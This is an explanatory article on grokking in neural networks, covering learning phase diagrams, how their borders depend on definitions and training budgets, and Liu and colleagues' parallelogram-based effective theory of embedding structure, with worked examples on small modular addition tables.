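# Phase diagrams and representation dynamics as explanations of grokking, and how far they extend to large language models

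## What are grokking and a learning phase diagram?

Grokking is delayed generalisation in neural networks. Early in training, the network answers its training examples almost perfectly but does little better than guessing on held-out examples. Only much later does it answer those well too, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), most of them at OpenAI, first reported the effect in *Grokking*, using very small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles. Researchers have since tried to explain it in two connected ways. They have drawn charts, modelled on the phase diagrams of physics, that show which training settings lead to grokking and which lead to something else. They have also built theories of how the arrangement of vectors inside a network changes during training.

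### The first observation

The best-known run in the paper concerns division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96. Power and colleagues trained a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of all possible division problems and tested it on the other half. The network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), not counting its input vectors. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. At a batch size of 512 examples, which the group used for most of its runs, a million steps is more than 100,000 passes through the same 4,656 problems.

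An ordinary stopping rule would have ended that run much earlier. Practitioners usually stop training when the network's error on held-out data starts to rise, because a rise is the classic sign of overfitting, in which the network fits the particular training examples rather than the pattern behind them. In this run, the held-out error rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000, and only then fell.

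Researchers discovered grokking by accident. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many example sums a model needs before it can add any two numbers, and they left some experiments running for days instead of hours. In the account in Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop the training. The novelist Robert Heinlein coined the word "grok" for an understanding so thorough that the observer becomes part of the thing observed.

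Power and colleagues made the million-step run deliberately extreme by switching off weight decay (explained below), to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a more typical delay. A one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 fitted its training examples quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them.

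Not every overfitted network groks with longer training. Power and colleagues tried a dozen operations and found that delayed generalisation was typical when the training set was close to the smallest that allowed generalisation. The training and held-out curves ran closer together with more data, and the delay grew steeply with less. When the task was combining permutations of five objects and the training set was about 25–30% of the full table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. The network never generalised within the time allowed on one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95% of the table for training.

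### The task and its split

Most later work uses modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Modular division reverses multiplication. Modulo 97, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1.

The attraction of such tasks is that the full set of possible examples is finite and small. Addition modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 of them, and they fit in one square table. The experimenter hides part of the table at random, trains on the rest, and checks whether the network can fill in the blanks. Modulo 5, with about half the entries hidden, the table might look like this:

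| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | ? | 0 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | ? | 2 | ? |

The training fraction is the share of entries that are visible, here 13 out of 25. Some papers call the hidden entries the test set and others call them the validation set, but in these experiments both terms mean the same thing.

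The network receives each number in this table as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input marks 3 as larger than 2 or next to 4, so the network can learn such facts only from the visible entries. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 and addition modulo 96 are therefore the same task for the network, because the two tables are identical once the symbols are renamed.

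Which entries are hidden matters, as well as how many. In the table above, 3 + 1 is visible while 1 + 3 is hidden. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) reproduced grokking on addition modulo 97 by training on a random half of the table. When they changed only the split, so that a + b and b + a were always both visible or both hidden, held-out accuracy stayed low across ten repeats. Both splits had the same number of training examples, but a random half contains at least one ordering of about 75% of the sums, while the paired half contains only 50%. These runs used no weight decay and stopped after 150,000 passes, so the network might still have generalised with weight decay or more training. They do show that the training fraction does not fully describe how much information the network gets. Some experimenters avoid the issue by counting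 a + b and b + a as a single example, which gives 55 examples instead of 100 for the numbers 0 to 9. Training fractions from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

### What happens during training

A network uses its weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, to compute an answer from its input. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many thousands of times. Each step measures the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right answers low probability, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the change.

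Loss can keep falling while accuracy stays flat, and grokking depends on this. An answer counts as correct once the network ranks it first, but the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. In Tian and colleagues' grokking run, training accuracy reached 100% at around pass 1,000, and the training loss then fell by another factor of ten, from about 0.002 to 0.0002, before held-out accuracy neared its maximum. The weights were still changing during the long stretch when the accuracy curves looked flat.

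The network first replaces each input symbol with an embedding, a list of numbers that starts out random and changes in training like any other weights. The part that turns embeddings into an answer is the decoder. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, built a toy model at MIT in which the two parts come apart cleanly. It looks up the embeddings of a and b, adds them, and feeds the sum to a small decoder network:

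answer = decoder(E(a) + E(b))

Because the embeddings and the decoder are separate, the experimenter can give each its own learning rate, so that one changes quickly while the other changes slowly. A flexible enough decoder can memorize the training answers one by one even if the embeddings are scattered at random. If the embeddings instead form a regular pattern, such as evenly spaced points on a line, the decoder can answer sums that were not in the training data. The theory of representations starts from this fact.

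Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, in addition to the update that reduces the loss. With the settings of Nanda and colleagues (learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1), the fraction is 0.1% per step, so a weight subject only to decay would halve in about 700 steps. Weights that the network needs to answer the training examples don't decay away, because the loss updates counteract the shrinkage. Weight decay is the most common form of regularisation in this research. Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler solutions. Power and colleagues compared training methods and found that weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalisation, relative to most of the alternatives.

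The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, describe how it falls once the training loss is negligible and weight decay is the only force left:

w(t) ≈ w(0) · e^(−γt)

where w(0) is the norm at the start, t the training time and γ the strength of weight decay. Halving γ doubles the time the norm takes to fall to any given level. Initialisation scale, finally, says how large the weights are before training begins. In *Omnigrok* it is a factor that multiplies all the standard starting weights. In the toy model it is the width of the range from which the experimenter draws the starting embeddings.

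### From physics to training runs

In physics, a phase diagram is a chart that shows the conditions under which a substance is solid, liquid or gas. The chart for water has temperature on one axis and pressure on the other, and lines divide it into regions for the different states. Anyone who knows the temperature and pressure can read off the water's state without knowing anything about its molecules.

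The axes of a learning phase diagram are training settings, such as the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and its regions are kinds of outcome. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues trained a network at every point on a grid of settings, noted when it passed 90% accuracy on the training examples and on the held-out ones, and coloured the point accordingly. Other pairs of axes are possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, sketches a map of regularisation strength against the share of data used for training, and warns against reading it as a universal law.

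A learning phase diagram resembles a phase diagram of water less than the shared name suggests. The diagram of water shows equilibrium states, which water settles into if left alone, and its boundaries are set by water's physical properties. A learning phase diagram shows the results of training runs that end when the experimenter stops them, and its boundaries depend partly on the thresholds the experimenter chose.

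The names of the four outcomes come from *Towards Understanding Grokking*, with these definitions:

| Outcome | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Held-out accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two is under 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | yes |
| Grokking | yes | yes | no |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

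All four phases can occur along a single axis. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes them in small networks as weight decay increases. With too little weight decay, the network memorises the training data but doesn't generalise. With more, it memorises first and generalises later. At higher values, training and held-out loss fall together, and with too much weight decay the network learns nothing.

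Three hypothetical runs illustrate the definitions. Run A passes 90% accuracy on its training examples at step 600 and on the held-out examples at step 1,300. The gap is 700 steps, so this is comprehension. Run B passes 90% on the training examples at step 800 but on the held-out examples only at step 42,000. The gap is 41,200 steps, so this is grokking. Run C passes 90% on the training examples at step 900, but is at 30% on the held-out examples when the experimenter stops it at step 100,000. This counts as memorisation, even though the run might have passed 90% on the held-out examples with more training.

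At step 100,000, the original division run's held-out accuracy was still barely above chance, so the last clause classifies the most famous example of grokking as memorisation. In this definition, "memorisation" means only that the network had not generalised by the deadline.

Other changes to the definitions also move the borders. Tian and colleagues keep the four names but require 95% accuracy at the end of training, and they count a run as comprehension only if held-out accuracy is already at least 50% when training accuracy reaches 95%. If run A had 20% held-out accuracy at that point and finished above 95% on both training and held-out examples, it would move from comprehension to grokking. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues themselves lowered the held-out threshold to 60% for a map of networks that classify handwritten digits. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) uses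 the same kind of scheme under other names ("instant generalization" for comprehension, for example) and gives each point the label that most of its repeated runs received, which hides any disagreement among them. The order of the regions is therefore safer to compare between papers than the exact position of a border.

Such maps show which settings produced a delay in small networks, but explaining why the borders lie where they do requires an account of what happens inside the network. It is also unclear whether that account, if it is correct, holds for large networks. In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported that researchers had studied grokking only in extremely small networks. The largest models of the time had up to a trillion parameters, according to MIT Technology Review, making them more than two million times the size of the network that learned to divide modulo 97. Pearce and colleagues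 raise the possibility that the largest models grok many things at different speeds during training. If so, a single accuracy curve for the whole model could look smooth even though the model learned individual skills late.

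## Which settings lead to grokking, and which avoid it?

Liu and colleagues mapped the four outcomes first in their toy model, in which a decoder receives the sum of two embeddings, and then in a small transformer. Each embedding in the toy model is a single number, so learning to add the numbers 0 to 9 means arranging ten points along a line. Counting a + b and b + a as one sum gives 55 sums, of which the group used 45 for training and held out ten. In one version of the task, the decoder picks the answer from a list (classification). In the other, it outputs a fixed random vector that stands for the answer (regression).

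Their second task is the permutation group S3, the six ways to reorder three objects. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the order matters, so all 36 pairs count as separate examples, 24 for training and 12 held out. Adding two numbers gives the same total in either order, so it can't represent this task. Instead, they embedded each reordering as a 3 × 3 matrix, and the model multiplies the two matrices.

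### Embeddings against decoder

The first map plots the embedding learning rate against the decoder learning rate, each from 0.00001 to 0.01, for the regression version of addition. The network memorises when the decoder learns fast and the embeddings learn slowly. When the embeddings learn fast and the decoder learns extremely slowly, the network eventually generalises, but the slow decoder delays it. The network generalises quickly only when the embeddings learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster.

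Liu and colleagues explain this as a competition between the embeddings and the decoder. For example, 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 have the same answer, but the embeddings start at random, so the two totals that reach the decoder might be 0.7 and −0.4. Training can lower the loss on these examples by moving the embeddings until the totals coincide, or by reshaping the decoder so that it answers 4 for both totals. Moving the embedding of 3 changes every sum that contains a 3, including held-out ones, while reshaping the decoder at two isolated points corrects two answers and may do nothing for the rest. Both changes happen at once, and the learning rates determine which one removes most of the error. Once a fast decoder has fitted all 45 answers, little error remains to move the embeddings, so they can stay nearly as scattered as they began.

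The next three maps cover both versions of addition and the regression version of S3. They hold the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and vary the decoder's learning rate and weight decay, and all three have a similar layout. A decoder with a high learning rate memorises if weight decay is low, but ends in confusion if weight decay is high, because it is then too simple to fit even the training examples. The learning rate matters here because each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a weight decay of 10, the top of the range for regression, a weight shrinks by 10% per step at a learning rate of 0.01 but by only 0.01% at 0.00001.

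Comprehension lies away from both of these corners, and grokking forms a band between comprehension and memorisation. Liu and colleagues call comprehension and grokking together the "Goldilocks zone" because useful embeddings form only there. A decoder with too much freedom can work without orderly embeddings, while one with too little can't use them. They compare the zone to evolution, in which scarce resources favour efficient solutions.

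Three other settings were each mapped against the decoder's learning rate. When that rate was low, small batches led to grokking and large batches to comprehension. Embeddings that started closer together did better. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin (2023), in *[Re] "Towards Understanding Grokking"*, independently reproduced the toy diagrams with their own code, although they first had to ask the original group for details missing from the paper, such as the decoder's activation function. The diagrams are coarse, however, because with ten held-out sums, each answer changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. A single hard-to-learn sum can therefore change a result from comprehension to grokking, or from grokking to memorisation.

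### Weight decay and dropout in transformers

Liu and colleagues trained the transformer on addition modulo 53, giving each number an embedding of 256 values. The network grokked when they trained the embeddings and the decoder (the rest of the network) with identical settings. It generalised much earlier when they applied weight decay to the decoder, a benefit they had not seen in the toy model. They conjecture that a network with far more adjustable numbers than the task requires needs weight decay to favour a simpler decoder, whereas the toy model, with one number per symbol, has less to simplify. They left this for further work.

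Dropout had an even stronger effect. It switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any particular few. With a high enough dropout rate, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. Dropout and weight decay are both standard remedies for overfitting, and both make it harder for the decoder to memorise individual answers, which fits the competition account. The experiment doesn't establish that account, because dropout also changes much else about training.

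Too much weight decay can also stop a transformer from generalising. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a language-model-style transformer with only 11,856 parameters on modular arithmetic, repeating each setting with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90%, then fell to zero.

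### The account of low-loss regions

Tian and colleagues explain the four outcomes without dividing the network into embeddings and decoder. They treat every possible setting of the network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The low-loss region for a set of examples contains every point where the loss on those examples is below some threshold. The training examples define one such region and the held-out examples define another, and the network does well on both sets where the regions overlap.

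Each outcome corresponds to a route through this space. In comprehension, training leads more or less directly into the overlap. In grokking, training first enters a part of the training region outside the held-out region and reaches the overlap only later, which is possible because the training loss is still falling. In memorisation, training stays outside the overlap, and in confusion it never reaches the training region.

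On this account, the regions depend only on the network and the data, while learning rate, weight decay and starting weights affect only the route training takes. Tian and colleagues therefore call the mismatch between the two regions the root cause of grokking and treat the training settings as secondary. Part of this is true by definition. If the regions coincided, every network that fitted the training examples would also do well on the held-out ones, so no choice of settings could produce a delay. The claim that real regions come closer to coinciding as the data grow needs evidence.

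To test it, the group built one large table of x to the power y modulo 1997 and made smaller tables from it by keeping only values of x and y below a limit n. Each smaller table is part of every larger one, so raising n adds examples without changing any existing answer. They trained on half of each table and mapped the outcomes across learning rates and weight decays for seven values of n between 97 and 1997. As n rose, memorisation became rarer and eventually vanished, while comprehension appeared and spread. Confusion was also common at large n.

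None of the seven maps contained a single case of grokking. Tian and colleagues argue that grokking requires a training set with enough information to determine the task, but not so much that the network cannot fit it in some other way. For this task, they say, the second condition had already failed by the time the first was met. An easier task should then bring grokking back, and when they replaced modulo 1997 with modulo 997, it appeared at n = 197, 397 and 597.

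The successful prediction supports the account, but the evidence for the regions themselves is indirect. Nobody can measure the volume of a region in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so the group infers the regions' alignment from the same maps that the alignment is supposed to explain. In a separate test, they pushed the training loss down and the held-out loss up to see how easily a network could reach a solution that works only on the training half. At n = 97, the network reached one easily. At n = 1997, it did not, but it no longer fitted the training half either, and the group acknowledges that the task may have become too hard to train on.

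The training budget also changed with the data. By the published formula, the smallest table got 150,000 weight updates and the largest about 62,000. A shorter budget could explain some of the confusion at large n, but it can't easily explain the spread of comprehension, which requires a network to fit and generalise within the time allowed.

### How the borders depend on definitions

How far a deadline can move a border follows from a calculation by Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. In their theory, weight decay leaves a small error on the training examples even after the network classifies them all correctly, and this error slowly drives the changes that lead to generalisation. When weight decay is weak, the time these changes take is roughly

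steps to generalise ≈ C / (η · γ)

where η is the learning rate, γ the weight decay and C a constant for the task and network. If training stops after T steps, only runs with η · γ above C/T generalise in time. The border between memorisation and grokking is then the curve η = C/(γT), which contains the experimenter's own budget T.

Suppose a run with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.001 generalises at step 20,000. With half the weight decay, it would need 40,000 steps. An experimenter who stops at step 24,000 labels the first run grokking and the second memorisation, and one who stops at step 50,000 labels both grokking.

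Pracher and colleagues tested the formula on addition modulo 23 with a grid of 7,560 single-hidden-layer networks, and then on 1,890 small transformers. In both, the border between memorisation and grokking followed the predicted curve where weight decay was weak. In the simpler networks, the border turned towards higher learning rates as weight decay increased. The theory also predicts this turn, because beyond a certain level of weight decay the network can't generalise however long it trains. The group fitted the constants to the observed border, so the match supports the shape of the curve but provides little evidence for its position.

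The match doesn't show which mechanism causes grokking either. Pracher and colleagues note that the same dependence on η · γ appears in linear models whose internal features never change. A theory in which the network reorganises its representations can therefore predict the same border as one in which it only shrinks its weights. Choosing between them requires measuring the network's internals during training.

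The meaning of "grokking" also varies between the papers:

| Study | Held-out accuracy required | Training budget | How it separates grokking from comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | above 90% | 100,000 steps | gap of at least 1,000 steps |
| Tian and colleagues | 95% at the end | about 62,000 to 150,000 steps in the seven maps | held-out accuracy below 50% when training accuracy reaches 95% |
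| Pracher and colleagues | 90% | 24,000 steps for the simpler networks | no comprehension category |
| Ootani | 70% at the best point | up to 1,200–1,500 passes through the data | no comprehension category |

Liu and colleagues define grokking by a gap in steps, which makes the label depend on training speed. Under their rule, a run that fits its training data at step 300 and generalises at step 900 counts as comprehension. If every learning rate were ten times smaller, the network would follow much the same path about ten times more slowly, fitting at around step 3,000 and generalising at around step 9,000. The gap would then be about 6,000 steps and the label would change to grokking, although training had only slowed down. Tian and colleagues use the gap in accuracy at one moment, so a uniform slowdown leaves their label unchanged. Some of the grokking on the slow side of the toy maps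 may therefore be ordinary slow learning.

On the other side of the band, some networks that appear only to memorise might grok if trained for longer. Shabalin and colleagues argue that, in the original map for networks that classify handwritten digits, the area labelled memorisation is an even more delayed form of grokking. They argue that true memorisation appears only when the map covers a wider range of settings.

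Whether a run counts as grokking can also depend on whether it is judged by loss or accuracy. In the blog post *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy*, a small image classifier trained on 512 synthetic pictures showed a clear delay in held-out loss but almost none in held-out accuracy. All four studies in the table would miss such a delay because they classify runs by accuracy.

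Random variation blurs the borders further. Ootani changed only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore the rounding errors. This flipped the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, some towards generalisation and some away from it, with no detectable change in the overall rate. Moving from a CPU to a GPU flipped the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds. In Ootani's earlier single runs, the GPU had appeared to suppress grokking, but the effect disappeared with more seeds.

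Tian and colleagues ran each point once, starting every run in a map from the same weights and seed. This makes neighbouring points easier to compare, but it doesn't show how far the border would move with another seed. To save time, once two consecutive weight decays at a given learning rate had ended in confusion, they also labelled all the higher ones as confusion. The broad areas of such a map are therefore more reliable than any single point near an edge.

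### Is grokking a sign of poor tuning?

Liu and colleagues infer from the position of the grokking band that grokking is probably "an undesirable phase that stems from improperly tuned hyperparameters", the settings that an experimenter chooses before training. Their transformer result supports this, since enough dropout removed the delay altogether. Later work by the paper's first author, Ziming Liu, also supports it. Liu had AI research agents monitor more than 100 quantities inside a network during training and propose changes based on them. *Discovering 108 tricks to accelerate grokking* (2026) reports 108 such changes that made the network generalise sooner. If so many different changes shorten the delay, its length is not a fixed property of the task.

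But good settings for one task can be bad for another. *NeuralGrok* (2025) compares two weight decays, 0.001 and 0.01, under an existing method for speeding up grokking. The larger value made the network generalise sooner on a + b modulo 97, but with it the network learned nothing on ac + bd − e modulo 7 in the same number of steps. The maps of Tian and colleagues also vary by task. Modulo 997, both xy and x² + 2y² had settings that led to comprehension, but their sum, x² + 2y² + xy, had none in the same sweep.

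Tian and colleagues instead treat grokking as a warning that there are too few training data for the size of the network. This can fit with the diagnosis of poor tuning, because their scheme allows comprehension wherever it allows grokking, so better settings could in principle remove the delay in every such case. Under their scheme, however, poor settings alone cannot produce grokking when data are plentiful. A badly tuned network with ample data would train slowly or fail, but its training and held-out accuracy would rise together. The results on the large tables modulo 1997 are consistent with this, since poor settings there led to confusion and never to grokking, but they cover only one function, with one seed per map.

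Tuning is thus a reasonable explanation of why one run groks while another, on the same data, generalises at once. It explains less well why the grokking run eventually generalises. The held-out examples play no part in the training loss, so a badly tuned network that has already fitted its training data could just as easily never generalise.

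## Why does a network that has memorised its data come to generalise?

A held-out example doesn't contribute to the training loss, but its symbols also appear in training examples. A network that never trains on 1 + 1 still adjusts its embedding of 1 whenever it trains on 1 + 2 or 1 + 3. Liu and colleagues built a theory of generalisation on this fact. They call it an effective theory, a physics term for a simplified description that keeps only the quantities needed to answer one question. Their theory keeps the toy model's embeddings and leaves out the decoder. It predicts from the list of training examples whether the embeddings will form a regular pattern and roughly how long that will take.

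### Parallelograms

The decoder in the toy model sees only the total of two embeddings. It therefore has to give two sums the same answer if their totals are equal:

E(i) + E(j) = E(m) + E(n)

Liu and colleagues call this relation a parallelogram because four points in a plane that satisfy it are the corners of one, with i opposite j and m opposite n. If each embedding is a single number, the four points lie on a line, and the equation means that the pair i and j has the same midpoint as the pair m and n.

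When embeddings form parallelograms, the network can apply answers learned from training examples to held-out ones. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If the embeddings of these four numbers form a parallelogram, the decoder receives the same input for both sums. A decoder that has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8 then also answers 14 for 5 + 9.

To show that training produces parallelograms, Liu and colleagues assume that the network reaches zero training loss and that its decoder is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different outputs. Suppose the training set contains 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. At zero loss, the decoder gives the same output for both. Because the decoder is injective, its inputs E(0) + E(3) and E(1) + E(2) must be equal, so the four embeddings form a parallelogram.

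Some parallelograms follow from others. Training on 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 gives E(0) + E(4) = E(1) + E(3), and training on 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 gives E(1) + E(5) = E(2) + E(4). Adding the two equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves E(0) + E(5) = E(2) + E(3). A network that has also trained on 0 + 5 can therefore answer 2 + 3. For the numbers 0 to 5, seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to force all six embeddings into evenly spaced points on a line. (The paper counts eight, but 2 + 4 appears twice in its list.)

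Liu and colleagues measure how much of this structure a trained network has with the representation quality index, or RQI:

RQI = parallelograms present in the embeddings / parallelograms possible for the full table

Evenly spaced points have an RQI of 1, and random points almost always have an RQI of 0. The two totals never match exactly in trained embeddings, so a parallelogram counts if they differ by less than a small tolerance.

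### How fast the pattern forms

The theory replaces the real training loss with a simpler one that depends only on the embeddings. It takes every two training examples with the same answer and penalises the distance between their totals:

effective loss = ℓ₀ / Z₀

where ℓ₀ is the average of |E(i) + E(j) − E(m) − E(n)|² over these pairs of examples, and Z₀ is the sum of |E(k)|² over all symbols. Liu and colleagues assume that the embeddings, once shifted to have a mean of zero and rescaled to a fixed spread, move in whatever direction lowers this loss fastest.

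Dividing by Z₀ matters because ℓ₀ alone can be minimised by shrinking every embedding to zero, which would make all totals coincide and leave the decoder unable to tell any sums apart. Shrinking all the embeddings by the same factor doesn't lower the ratio, just as doubling them multiplies both ℓ₀ and Z₀ by four. As a result, Z₀ stays constant during training and the embeddings can't collapse. Their sum, C = E(0) + E(1) + …, also stays constant, because each parallelogram pushes two embeddings one way and two the other by the same amount. This requires the sum to start at zero, which the shift to a mean of zero guarantees.

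The effective loss is simple enough to solve. If R is the list of all the embeddings, then

dR/dt = −H R

where H is a matrix that depends on which examples are in the training set (the second derivatives of ℓ₀, divided by Z₀). The equation omits a term that multiplies all embeddings by a common factor, which changes their overall size but not their pattern.

The solution splits the starting embeddings into components that evolve independently. Each component is an eigenvector of H, an arrangement that H merely multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue λ:

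R(t) = a₁v₁e^(−λ₁t) + a₂v₂e^(−λ₂t) + a₃v₃e^(−λ₃t) + …

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the eigenvectors, in order of increasing eigenvalue, and a₁, a₂ and so on give the amount of each at the start. A component with a large eigenvalue fades quickly, and one with an eigenvalue of zero never fades.

Two eigenvalues are always zero. Shifting all the embeddings by the same amount breaks no parallelogram, and neither does stretching a line of evenly spaced points. These two components together make up exactly such a line, so every other component is a distortion of it. The third eigenvalue, λ₃, belongs to the distortion that fades most slowly, and therefore determines when the line appears. Liu and colleagues call it the grokking rate. If η is the learning rate of the embeddings, the slowest distortion shrinks to about 37% of its original size in

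n = 1 / (λ₃ · η) steps

and to about 5% in three times as many.

With too few training examples, λ₃ is also zero. At least one distortion of the embeddings is then consistent with every equation from the training set, so training never removes whatever amount of it was present in the random starting values. On this account, the critical dataset size is the smallest amount of data that makes λ₃ positive. A rival account derives it from the relative efficiency of memorising and generalising circuits.

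### An example with four numbers

The numbers 0 to 3 have ten possible sums, and only three equations connect them:

| Equation | Training examples that supply it |
|---|---|
| E(0) + E(2) = 2E(1) | 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 |
| E(0) + E(3) = E(1) + E(2) | 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 |
| E(1) + E(3) = 2E(2) | 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 |

Suppose the training set is 0 + 2, 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. The pairs with equal sums give two equations, E(0) + E(3) = E(1) + E(2) and E(1) + E(3) = 2E(2). The second puts the embedding of 3 as far beyond 2 as 2 is beyond 1. Substituting it into the first gives E(0) = 2E(1) − E(2), which puts 0 the same distance on the other side of 1, so all four embeddings are evenly spaced. Since 2E(1) = E(0) + E(2), the decoder receives the same input for the held-out sum 1 + 1 as for 0 + 2, and the network answers 2.

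The example 0 + 2 doesn't help position the embeddings, because no other training example has the same answer. It only teaches the network which output goes with that total. The other four held-out sums, 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 3 + 3, have answers that no other sum shares, so those answers never appear in training and no parallelogram can supply them. The theory therefore predicts correct answers for only six of the ten sums, even when the embeddings are perfectly spaced.

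Without 2 + 2, only E(0) + E(3) = E(1) + E(2) remains. The positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 satisfy it, since 0 + 6 = 1 + 5, but they are not evenly spaced. The total for 1 + 1 is 2 while the total for 0 + 2 is 5, so the decoder need not give them the same answer. Replacing 2 + 2 with 0 + 0 has the same effect, although the training set still has five examples.

The eigenvalues follow from the coefficients of the equations. With the original five examples, these are (1, −1, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −2, 1). Multiplying each list by itself, entry by entry, and adding up gives 4 and 6, and multiplying one by the other gives 2. The eigenvalues of H that aren't zero, in units of 1/Z₀, then solve

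(4 − λ)(6 − λ) − 2² = 0

so λ = 5 ± √5, or about 2.76 and 7.24. The smaller one is λ₃.

Adding 1 + 1 to the training set supplies the remaining equation, with coefficients (1, −2, 1, 0). This equation is the difference between the other two, so it places no new restriction on the embeddings. It does change the speed, because the nonzero eigenvalues become 4 and about 6.67, counting each of the three equations once in the average.

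| Training set | Equations | λ₃, in units of 1/Z₀ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 1 + 3 | 1 | 0 | no pull towards a line |
| the same, plus 2 + 2 | 2 | 2.76 | line forms |
| the same, plus 2 + 2 and 1 + 1 | 3 | 4 | line forms sooner |

The slowest distortion now fades in about 31% less time. More data can therefore shorten the delay before the network generalises, even when the existing data already determine the pattern. This is consistent with Power and colleagues' finding that the delay rose steeply as they removed training examples.

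### Tests against trained networks

Liu and colleagues tested the theory mainly on addition of the numbers 0 to 9, giving each number its own embedding. They first used each trained network's embeddings to predict its accuracy on the full addition table. They counted as correct all the training examples and every held-out sum that formed a parallelogram with a training example. The predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy. Part of the agreement is automatic because both figures include the training examples, but accuracy on the held-out sums also followed the prediction.

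The theory also predicts how much data the network needs. For random training sets of different sizes, the group calculated how often the examples determine a unique line. The probability rose sharply around a training fraction of 0.4, or 22 of the 55 sums. In training runs, the number of steps needed to reach an RQI above 0.95 also rose steeply near 0.4. Below that fraction, the networks generally failed to reach it within 10,000 steps.

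The evidence on timing is weaker. The paths of the ten embeddings in a trained network looked similar to the calculated ones, and both sets settled into a line after about three times 1/(λ₃ · η) steps. Across many training sets, structure formed faster when λ₃ was larger, as predicted. Liu and colleagues call this agreement qualitative. Their chart also uses 1/(2λ₃ · η) for the predicted time, half the value in the text, so the comparison supports the trend more than the predicted number of steps.

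Trained networks usually formed fewer parallelograms than their data implied. With the numbers 0 to 3 and all six examples needed for the three equations, some runs produced an evenly spaced line, while others satisfied only some of the equations or none. A decoder that learned ten times more slowly than the embeddings gave better results than one that learned ten times faster. The theory can't predict this difference because it doesn't include the decoder's learning rate.

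On the permutation group S3, the transition came at a training fraction of about 0.5. Deducing a new parallelogram in S3 takes three known ones, compared with two for addition, because the order of multiplication matters. The networks often did better than expected from their parallelograms, so they must also have had another way to generalise.

### Supplying the pattern in advance

Structure correlated with accuracy in these tests, and later work found similar correlations in other networks. In *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026), networks learned to multiply complex numbers built from arithmetic modulo 7. A measure of how well their internal features matched the algebra stayed low before grokking and rose sharply during it. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), regular patterns in the similarities between embeddings were absent during memorisation and appeared as held-out accuracy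 began to rise. Neither result shows whether better embeddings cause generalisation or merely accompany it.

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, tested the causal claim by choosing the embeddings themselves. They trained a feed-forward network on addition modulo 113, using 25% of the table, with four ways of representing each number:

| Embedding | Information it gives the network | Result |
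|---|---|---|
| One-hot (a separate position for each number) | none about how the numbers are related | grokking |
| From an OpenAI text-embedding model | general facts about the numbers | grokking |
| Binary digits | numerical order | steady improvement |
| Sines and cosines of the number | the wrap-around structure of the task | fitted and generalised together |

The delay disappeared only when the embedding contained information relevant to the task. Binary digits, for example, removed the sharp jump for modular addition but not for modular multiplication.

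A network can also start with useful embeddings taken from a smaller one. Xu and colleagues trained a small model until it generalised partially, then used its embeddings to initialise a larger model, which generalised with almost no delay. In one task, the small model had three hidden units and could not exceed 75% accuracy, because a perfect solution needs four, but its embeddings still let the larger model generalise without the usual delay.

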